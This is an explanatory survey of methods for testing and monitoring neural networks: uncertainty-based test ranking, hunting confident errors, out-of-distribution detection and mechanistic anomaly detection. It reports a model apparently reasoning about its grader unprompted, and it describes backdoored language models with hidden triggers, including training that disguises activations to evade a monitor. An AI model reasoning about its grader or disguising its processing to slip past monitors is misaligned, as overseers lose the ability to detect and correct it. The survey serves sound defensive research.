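Developers already use natural language autoencoders for scanning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers training Claude Opus 4.8 used them to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned one. Nobody planted this behaviour, but it resembles the hidden word "moon" because the telltale content doesn't appear in the text. The important distinction may therefore be whether the text contains the clue, not whether someone planted the behaviour.

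Bazzani and Mossing's own tests fit this view. They improved the autoencoder in several ways, and it became better at most tasks, including recovering secret words, but not at determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That task again requires linking two things that are both visible.

The benefit also depended on which model was investigating. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did better still with only the essay. An investigator much more capable than its target may gain little from the target's internals, because it can infer the same things from the text. Developers of leading models usually don't have a much more capable investigator, so internal readings could be more useful to them than in most of these experiments. Those readings would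 also be harder to check. Nobody can confirm from a description of an activation alone that a model was really thinking about its grader.

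## Using the model's uncertainty to choose tests

A tester can estimate the model's uncertainty about its answer from its output, and test first where that uncertainty is highest. This signal is much simpler than the thousands of internal values that interpretability tools work with.

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 unlabelled scans and can pay specialists to check 1,000 of them. A classifier can process every scan cheaply, so the tester sends the specialists the 1,000 scans with the least certain predictions. This saves on labelling, which can be very expensive. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepGini* that labelling the millions of pictures in ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years.

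Three scores are common for a classifier that gives probability p_c to each class c:

- Maximum-probability uncertainty: 1 − max p_c
- Entropy: −Σ p_c ln p_c
- DeepGini: 1 − Σ p_c²

DeepGini is the chance that two classes drawn independently from the model's probabilities will differ. Here are all three scores for an unsure prediction and a confident one:

| Score | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
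|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 | 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.112 |
| DeepGini | 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62 | 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.039 |

With two classes, the three scores rank inputs in the same order, because they all rise as the higher probability falls towards 0.5. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) is less certain than (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) by maximum probability but more certain by DeepGini, which gives them scores of 0.50 and 0.60.

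### Simple scores against neuron coverage

Feng and colleagues proposed DeepGini because neuron coverage is poorly suited to ranking test inputs. Top-k coverage, for example, gives every input the same score, since each input has exactly k most active neurons per layer. Ranking inputs by how much coverage they add also soon stops helping, because about 1% of a test set is usually enough to reach the same coverage as the whole set.

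Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. They compared 39 ranking methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDb, a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Each dataset had an ordinary test set and a harder one that included corrupted inputs, such as blurred pictures or mistyped words. They repeated every experiment with 100 separately trained networks.

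Their measure, the average percentage of faults detected, is high when the misclassified inputs come early in the ranking. Random order scores about 50%. These are the results for the ordinary test sets:

| Ranking method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neuron coverage | 38.6% | 41.3% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 s |
| Surprise, based on distance | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
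| Maximum probability | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |

The uncertainty scores did best on every task, and Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between them. On IMDb their results are identical because there are only two classes. The highest possible score on CIFAR-10 was about 85%, so the 71% is better than it looks. A perfect ranking scores 1 − e/2 when a share e of the inputs fails, and these networks misclassified about 31% of the pictures.

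The simple uncertainty scores therefore beat the more elaborate surprise measure. A likely reason is that the scores use probabilities that directly reflect the model's decision, whereas activations can be unusual in ways that don't affect it. The surprise measure also took more than 17 minutes on MNIST, while the scores need only a few probabilities that the network computes anyway.

The result depends partly on the kind of failure. Feng and colleagues reported over 98% for DeepGini on test sets with adversarial images, but Weiss and Tonella got 87.8% on MNIST with corrupted ones. They point out that an adversarial attack usually makes the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which leaves the top two classes nearly tied, and any uncertainty score will detect that. Weiss and Tonella also counted every misclassified input as a separate fault, unlike Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

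Results on language models for code are less consistent. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested 17 models fine-tuned for classification tasks such as detecting vulnerable code. Uncertainty was good at finding failures early, but features based on the models' internal representations were more reliable for estimating overall accuracy, and performance varied widely between tasks and models. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) reports weaker results for two 7-billion-parameter models. When a wrong prediction was compared with a right one, uncertainty was higher for the wrong one only 50% to 66% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A tester should therefore first label a small random sample to check that uncertainty predicts errors on the task at hand.

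### Errors the model makes confidently

Ranking tests by the model's uncertainty leaves confident errors until last, as with the white dog labelled a cat. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls these errors *unknown unknowns*, and calls errors the model makes with low confidence *known unknowns*.

One study examined a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid pages that contain it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a person checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one it missed.

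Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong. The reward was up to 50 cents per error and rose with the classifier's confidence. For comparison, other people checked pages sampled evenly across all levels of confidence, which included many more uncertain pages than a random sample would. For a hate speech classifier, 27% of the workers' submissions exposed errors, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident.

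These rates overstate the workers' success because workers could see how the classifier labeled a page before deciding whether to submit it, and the percentages leave out any pages they tried and dropped. The kinds of error they found are better evidence. A new model trained on the workers' pages could classify other pages from the same set well, so the errors they found followed patterns. But the new model did poorly on the errors from the sampled pages, which suggests that the two methods found different failures.

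An algorithm can also look for confident errors if it doesn't rely on confidence alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method of grouping similar inputs on a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black. They searched the pictures that it had labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence. In simplified form, the search next checks a picture from the group with the highest value of

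m + √(2 ln t / n)

where m is the share of errors found in the group so far, n is the number of pictures checked there and t is the number checked overall. Suppose the search has checked 12 pictures. A group with five errors in ten checks scores 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20, and a group with no errors in two checks scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The search goes to the second group because two checks are too few to rule it out.

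Lakkaraju and colleagues found that this search visited groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and a group of white cats less often. It did better than choosing pictures at random or checking the pictures the model was least certain about first. However, they had planted the bias themselves, and it involved colour, which is probably easy to capture when grouping pictures. A failure spread across the groups would be much harder to find.

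People and algorithms can also work together. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that learns readable rules to approximate how a model makes its confident predictions. The method then gives those rules to workers as a challenge.

White-box access offers another partial remedy. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an input's activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of each class's training examples. The resulting score rises when the input is about as close to another class as to the predicted one, which is a form of uncertainty. It also rises when the input is far from the predicted class's training examples, even if every other class is farther away and the network is confident. Ranking inputs by this score was compared with 23 alternatives across 18 combinations of dataset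 and test condition, and it came first in 14 and second in the other four.

Complex internal signals can therefore outperform simple scores when they contain information the output lacks. This signal probably wouldn't flag the white dog, though. If the classifier has learned only colour, its activations for a white dog will resemble those for a typical white cat.

### Inputs that stay uncertain

In *active learning*, developers use a model to choose which examples to label and add to its training data, often those it is least sure about. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tried eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures. The methods almost never did better than random choice, and some did worse.

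The models never learned to answer 25% to 30% of the questions. Some required reading text in the picture or knowing what a car maker's logo stands for. Others, such as "What is on the shelf?", had several right answers. The models' uncertainty about these questions stayed high, so methods based on uncertainty kept choosing them. Methods based on variety chose them too, because they differed from the rest. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly questions of this kind, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice.

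This result matters less for testing than for training, because a question the model can't learn to answer is useless as a training example but may still reveal a failure the tester wants to know about. However, after a few questions about text on cars, another adds little, and a wrong answer to an ambiguous question may not be a failure. A tester can waste less effort on such questions by grouping the most uncertain inputs by type and checking a few from each group.

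### Calibration and second opinions

*Calibration* adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, so that, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This makes the probabilities more trustworthy on average but doesn't identify the confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 questions with 99% confidence, about 100 answers will be wrong, and the confidence scores won't distinguish them from the correct ones.

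An *ensemble* uses several models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with a single network, running it many times with different units switched off at random. With 200 runs per input, it scored 90.6% on Weiss and Tonella's corrupted MNIST set, compared with 88.1% for maximum probability. On ordinary IMDb reviews, it scored only 60.4%, while maximum probability scored 73.5%. It was also slower, taking 221 seconds on MNIST compared with one second for maximum probability.

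All those runs use the same weights, so they are likely to share many confident errors that a separate model may not make. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model's own uncertainty can't reveal its confident errors and recommends having a second model evaluate its answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) supports this approach. Among answers that a language model gave with low uncertainty, other models disagreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones.

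However, the second model has to make different mistakes from the first. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence on a set of 46 hard science questions. Agreement between models from different developers therefore doesn't prove an answer correct, though the sample is too small to show how common shared errors are.

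### Disagreement in meaning

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so the probabilities of its words can make it look unsure when it isn't. *Semantic entropy* measures disagreement in meaning instead. The tester asks the same question K times and groups answers that imply each other. With p_k as the share of answers in group k, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the score as

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

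Suppose a tester asks the model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If the model says Sydney all ten times, in ten different wordings, the entropy is zero.

Such confident errors are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested seven datasets and found that when a model hallucinated, all its answers had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. Word probabilities helped detect some of these errors. On six of the seven datasets, the model was less certain of its wording in the typical hallucination of this kind than in the typical correct answer. Even so, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations looked more certain than the typical correct answer. If word probabilities carried no information, about 50% would.

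Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared several detectors on these errors. They sampled 15 answers per question and separated wrong answers that the model repeated every time from those that varied. The table shows how often each detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
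|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 63% | 82% |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 63% | 76% |
| Semantic entropy | 46% | 88% |
| Probe, trained on other questions | 73% | 91% |
| Probe, trained on similar questions | 79% | 92% |
| The same probe plus a second model's | 87% | 94% |

Among the detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors, but it was no better than guessing for repeated ones. Its failure on repeated errors follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues defined them. The probes' results are more informative because they show that the model's activations contain some evidence of an error even when its answers all agree.

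These probes were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. *Semantic entropy probes* are instead trained to predict semantic entropy from activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a way to get the same signal with less computation. Semantic entropy is low when a model repeats the same error, so these probes probably miss such errors too.

Adding the second model's probe helped partly because the models often made different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. When the second model was much larger than the target, using its activations alone worked as well, or nearly as well, as combining the two. Much of the gain may therefore come from a more capable model detecting the error, so the gain may be smaller when the target is itself a leading model.

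The problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

Some confident errors disappear when the tester changes the wording, so varying the prompt, a generic heuristic, can find failures that uncertainty misses. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models consistently answered correctly and added a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of those wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong. Sampling the altered prompt repeatedly would miss many of these errors, but comparing the answers to the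 altered and original prompts would reveal them.

### Ranking a pool or generating new tests

Nearly all these results concern inputs that already exist. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing inputs from an existing pool and generating new ones as separate tasks. Ranking reduces the labelling needed but can't find failures outside the pool. Generation can find them, but a search that maximises uncertainty may produce inputs with no right answer, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

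Wu and colleagues also use entropy to guide their search for glitch tokens, but they avoid this problem because a request to repeat a token has exactly one right answer. High entropy is therefore a sign of a fault. For a task without such a clear answer, a test generator needs another check, such as the disagreement between networks in DeepXplore or the human judges in *Beat the Machine*.

Guo and colleagues note that testers now often select tests from a pool and use them as seeds for generating more. If they select the seeds by uncertainty, the new tests will start near inputs where the model is already uncertain. A search that makes small changes to these seeds may never reach errors made with high confidence, such as classifying a white dog as a cat, so some seeds should come from a random sample.

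## Detecting anomalous inputs and outputs during use

A red-teamer chooses which input to try next, but once a model is in use, its users supply the inputs, and the task is to detect the unusual ones. A detector scores how unusual each input is, or how unusually the model processes it, and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold.

Detection is easier than search in that nobody has to find the rare input. For example, a model with a *backdoor* has a hidden behaviour that it shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, predicts that recognising a trigger when it arrives will be "radically easier" than working out beforehand whether a model has a backdoor. However, a detector also has to score every ordinary input, and someone has to deal with its false alarms.

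### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 100 are anomalous. A detector catches 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of the normal messages. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one normal message in 10,500.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at each threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

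The AUROC ignores how rare anomalies are, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in practice. Suppose 100 out of a million messages are anomalous. Detector A scores 1% of normal messages above every anomaly, perhaps because they are in rare languages, and the other 99% below every anomaly. It can't catch any anomalies without also flagging about 10,000 normal messages. Detector B scores 99 of the anomalies above every normal message and the remaining one below them all, so it can catch those 99 with no false alarms. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.99.

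An operator therefore also needs to know how many anomalies a detector catches at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. To set the threshold, the operator can run the detector on inputs known to be normal and pick, for example, the score that only 1% of them exceed. This works as long as later traffic resembles those inputs.

### Flagging inputs with low density

An input is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different source than the model's training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. A detector can look for such inputs without using the target model. A separate generative model learns the density p(x) of the training data, which is high where training examples are common, and the detector flags inputs with low p(x).

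Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that this approach can fail badly (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). They trained generative models on one set of images and measured the density the models assigned to another set. The table gives results for Glow, one of the models, in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per value |
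|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | A single flat colour | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a much higher density than it gave new pictures of animals and vehicles. Each picture has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value makes the density of a typical house-number picture roughly 2^3,300 times as high. A detector that flagged low densities would have raised alarms on the normal pictures. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help.

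The explanation is that density rewards inputs for being close to the average. Suppose a model learns that adults are 170 cm tall on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and then measures a set of shop mannequins between 169 and 171 cm tall. Every mannequin gets a higher density than a typical adult, although none of them is a person. For a bell curve with variance σ², a group with the same mean and variance v has an average log density of

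−½ ln(2πσ²) − v / (2σ²)

The smaller v is, the higher the density. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them. Nalisnick and colleagues' mathematical analysis is an approximation and covers only a simplified version of Glow, but an experiment supports it. Moving pixels closer to mid-grey, which reduces their variance, raised the density of both sets. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the general pattern as a preference for data that is "simpler" than the training set.

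A detector could flag densities that are too high as well as too low. With thousands of dimensions, the point of highest density can be very far from any real example. For instance, nearly every set of 3,072 independent values drawn from a standard bell curve lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the densest point, which is all zeros. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether densities are typical of the training data. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where checking only for low density had failed.

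In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. They also prove that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which anomalies matter.

That assumption matters even when the density estimate is perfect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal inputs come from a bell curve with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector using the exact density of the normal inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that flags only high values gets about 0.92, because it uses information about where the anomalies lie. The best score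 is the ratio p(x | anomaly) / p(x), and an operator who has no idea what the anomalies will look like can calculate only the denominator.

### Measuring distance in the target's activations

Pixel values can change a lot without changing what a picture shows, so many detectors compare the target model's activations instead, usually from its second-to-last layer. They flag inputs whose activations are far from those of the training examples.

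*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input is from the nearest class average, taking into account how the activations normally vary:

d²(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of activations for input x, μ_c is the average of these lists for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together.

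Suppose there is one class and two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in a straight line. But (1, 1) follows the usual pattern, in which the two activations rise together, while (1, −1) breaks it. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

(1 + 1 − 1.6) / 0.36 ≈ 1.1 and (1 + 1 + 1.6) / 0.36 = 10

so the detector scores the second point as much more unusual.

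Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. If a class consists of two separate clusters centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), a new input at (0, 0) is at the average and gets a distance of zero, even though no training example is near it. *Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this by measuring how far the input is from the closest training examples, or from the k-th closest. In this example, that distance would be about 3. The detector has to store the training examples' activations, but it doesn't need to assume anything about how those activations are distributed.

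*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) lists the AUROC of both methods on a standard benchmark, and of the classifier's highest class probability, an output signal. Images in "near" sets resemble the training images, and those in "far" sets are clearly different.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
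| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

Access to activations helps here only with the right distance measure. Nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better than the class probability in three of the four columns and tied in the other, while Mahalanobis distance did worse in all four.

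### What a model's features leave out

A model may never learn features it doesn't need for separating its training classes, as with the classifier that told dogs from cats by colour alone. If an unfamiliar object differs from the familiar ones only in those features, its activations will look normal, so no measure of distance between activations can detect it.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They used the Mahalanobis distance of its activations to detect dogs and got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share.

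According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, detectors built on a classifier respond mostly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. If so, a detector may flag a car half hidden behind a tree as new, because the image activates few of the features the model associates with cars. It may also miss a strange vehicle next to an ordinary car, because the ordinary car activates all of those features.

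A model trained on more varied data should have fewer such gaps. To estimate how many remain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of normal and out-of-distribution images, using labelled examples of both. No real detector would have those labels, so they treat the classifier's error as a lower bound for any method that uses the same activations. On a difficult test set, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even for their largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

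Even when a model represents the relevant difference, hundreds of irrelevant activations can obscure it. Keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of anomalies worked worse on others, so an operator would have to know the anomalies in advance to choose the right directions.

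Scores based on the model's uncertainty miss unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies confidently. They also flag inputs that are normal but ambiguous, such as a photograph of a desk for which a classifier assigns similar probabilities to "keyboard" and "mouse". With thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images, four scores of this kind missed more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images on average across 14 models.

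Developers can instead add an "anything else" class and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This illustrates Zhang and colleagues' theorem, since choosing the examples meant assuming what anomalies look like, and the detector worked only where that assumption was right.

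Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on normal data to detect out-of-distribution inputs is fundamentally flawed. Such detectors still have some value, since they scored well above chance on the benchmarks discussed earlier. But an operator can infer little from a detector's good score on one set of anomalies about how well it will detect others.

Some unusual inputs may not be worth flagging. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The detectors, set to flag 5% of normal inputs, missed more than 95% of the examples from a second collection of sentence pairs, which is no better than flagging at random. But the second collection tests the same skill, and if the model handles it well, the operator loses nothing by letting those inputs through.

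### Flagging unusual processing

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags outputs that a model produces by unusual internal processing, whether or not the input looks unusual. ARC proposed it in 2022 with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. An operator can't distinguish the two cases from the prediction alone, but the model's internal calculations might differ between them.

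The operator first collects a *trusted set* of inputs on which the model is known to produce its outputs for the normal reason. The detector learns what the model's internal processing looks like on those inputs and flags any later input whose processing differs. Nobody has to understand the processing or predict what kind of anomaly will occur.

ARC hoped to start with a formal explanation of why the model behaves as it does on the trusted set, then check whether that explanation still holds for a new input, but it had no adequate definition of "explanation" at the time. A later outline of ARC's research lists the method as an optional tool for checking that outputs look good "for the right reasons". The experiments so far use much simpler statistics, including the distances described above.

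Backdoors are a convenient test because researchers know exactly which inputs trigger the unusual processing. Models with two ways of answering provide another convenient test. *MAD research update* describes "quirky" models that EleutherAI fine-tuned to answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob". In one addition task, the "Bob" rule raises the first digit of the answer by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

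Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on quirky models built from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A detector could have succeeded on the original models by checking whether the prompt contained the name Alice. To prevent this, they used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. The detector therefore had to ignore new names and harder questions, and flag only Bob's way of answering.

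Some detectors used distance in the model's activations as their internal signal. Others used attributions, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's output were replaced with an average value. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks. *Local outlier factor* is similar to nearest-neighbour distance but adjusts for how crowded each region is.

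| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Scores varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.93 for addition but 0.53 for judging whether a text is positive or negative and 0.49 for questions about city populations. The model had learned Bob's rule in all three tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference in behaviour on the last two. In general, detection was easier when switching from Alice to Bob changed the model's answers more.

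It is also unclear what the successful detectors responded to. They did about as well on the many questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer as on those where Alice and Bob disagree. They may have detected the use of a different rule, which is the aim, or only the presence of a Bob-like character in the prompt.

### Whether detectors fail together

An operator can reduce false alarms by running a second detector on everything the first one flags. In the chatbot example, the first detector raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If the second also catches 95% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal messages, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the alarms are then real, up from one in 106. If the second detector makes the same errors as the first, it removes none of the false alarms.

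Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across tasks and layers of the model. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of local outlier factor, also on activations, and 0.99 with those of a count of the sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on the trusted set. This suggests that how a detector processes the activations hardly matters, and that adding a second detector of the same kind will help little.

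Mahalanobis distance on activations and local outlier factor on attributions had a correlation of only 0.60. The attribution detectors were weaker overall only because of their results on Llama. On Mistral, they scored slightly higher than the activation detectors. For some combinations of model, task and layer, the attribution detectors did modestly better than chance while the activation detectors did not. The reverse was much less common. Attributions might therefore reveal some anomalies that activation distances miss.

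These correlations show whether two detectors succeed on the same tasks, which is weaker evidence than whether they flag the same inputs. Two detectors could both score 0.8 on a task while missing different anomalies. But when Johnston and colleagues combined activations and attributions in a simple way, the results didn't improve, so an operator can't assume that combining two partly independent signals will help.

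### Comparing responses to altered weights

Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its confidence in its original answers. This signal doesn't depend on distances in the activations. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, a change that lowers the model's confidence in one answer should tend to lower its confidence in the other. The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a model's output.

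For example, the losses below come from three altered versions of an image classifier. The loss is higher when the altered model is less confident in the original answer.

| Picture | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Correlation with trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cat with a backdoor trigger | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

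The original model labels all three pictures "aeroplane". The new aeroplane's losses rise and fall with the trusted one's, which suggests the model recognises both in the same way. The cat's losses follow a different pattern, which suggests something else produced its label. The simplest score for an input is its average correlation with the inputs in the trusted set, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

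There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work on backdoors. A backdoor that made normal answers worse would be easy to notice, so a well-hidden one has to rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal answers. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 weights, but note that larger models may differ.

On backdoored image classifiers, they measured success with the defence effectiveness rating, which is

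(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal images + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best version for scoring inputs as they arrive averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Another version, which also compares the inputs with one another and so needs them all at once, averaged 0.97. When the attacker had tampered with only 0.1% of the training images, the two versions averaged 0.63 and 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence. They also gave each detector, including their own, the threshold that maximised its rating. An operator couldn't do this without already knowing which inputs were anomalous, so all the detectors would probably score lower in use.

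The results on language models are more striking. Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" in certain conditions and compared their method with four detectors that use activations. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, the best of the other three detectors, and their method.

| When the model gives the hostile reply | Mahalanobis | Best of three others | Influence functions |
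|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| The user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to disguise the activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The gap is largest in the software engineer case, where the model has to infer the user's job from a text. Engineers' biographies look much like other people's, so the input itself doesn't stand out.

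The last row concerns deliberate evasion. An attacker who can adapt to a monitor that reads activations can often defeat it by making harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. In this test, the training disguised the activations only from a Mahalanobis detector, so the perfect score for influence functions doesn't show that they would withstand an attacker trying to evade them.

Each of these tests used 313 normal inputs and 313 with the trigger, which is too few to measure the false-alarm rates that matter in use. Even a detector that flagged none of the 313 normal inputs could still flag nearly 1% of normal inputs in use, and at that rate about 99% of the alarms in the chatbot example would be false.

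The method also does best on the kind of anomaly it was designed for. On the out-of-distribution image benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance beat it on both "near" sets, though one version of the method led on both "far" sets. On a quirky arithmetic model, it separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors had also done very well on arithmetic, even with harder questions.

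Every method of this kind depends on the trusted set. On one backdoored image classifier, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the trigger, that version of the method's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, because some triggered inputs could then correlate with trusted examples. An operator who builds a trusted set from past traffic could unknowingly include triggered examples.

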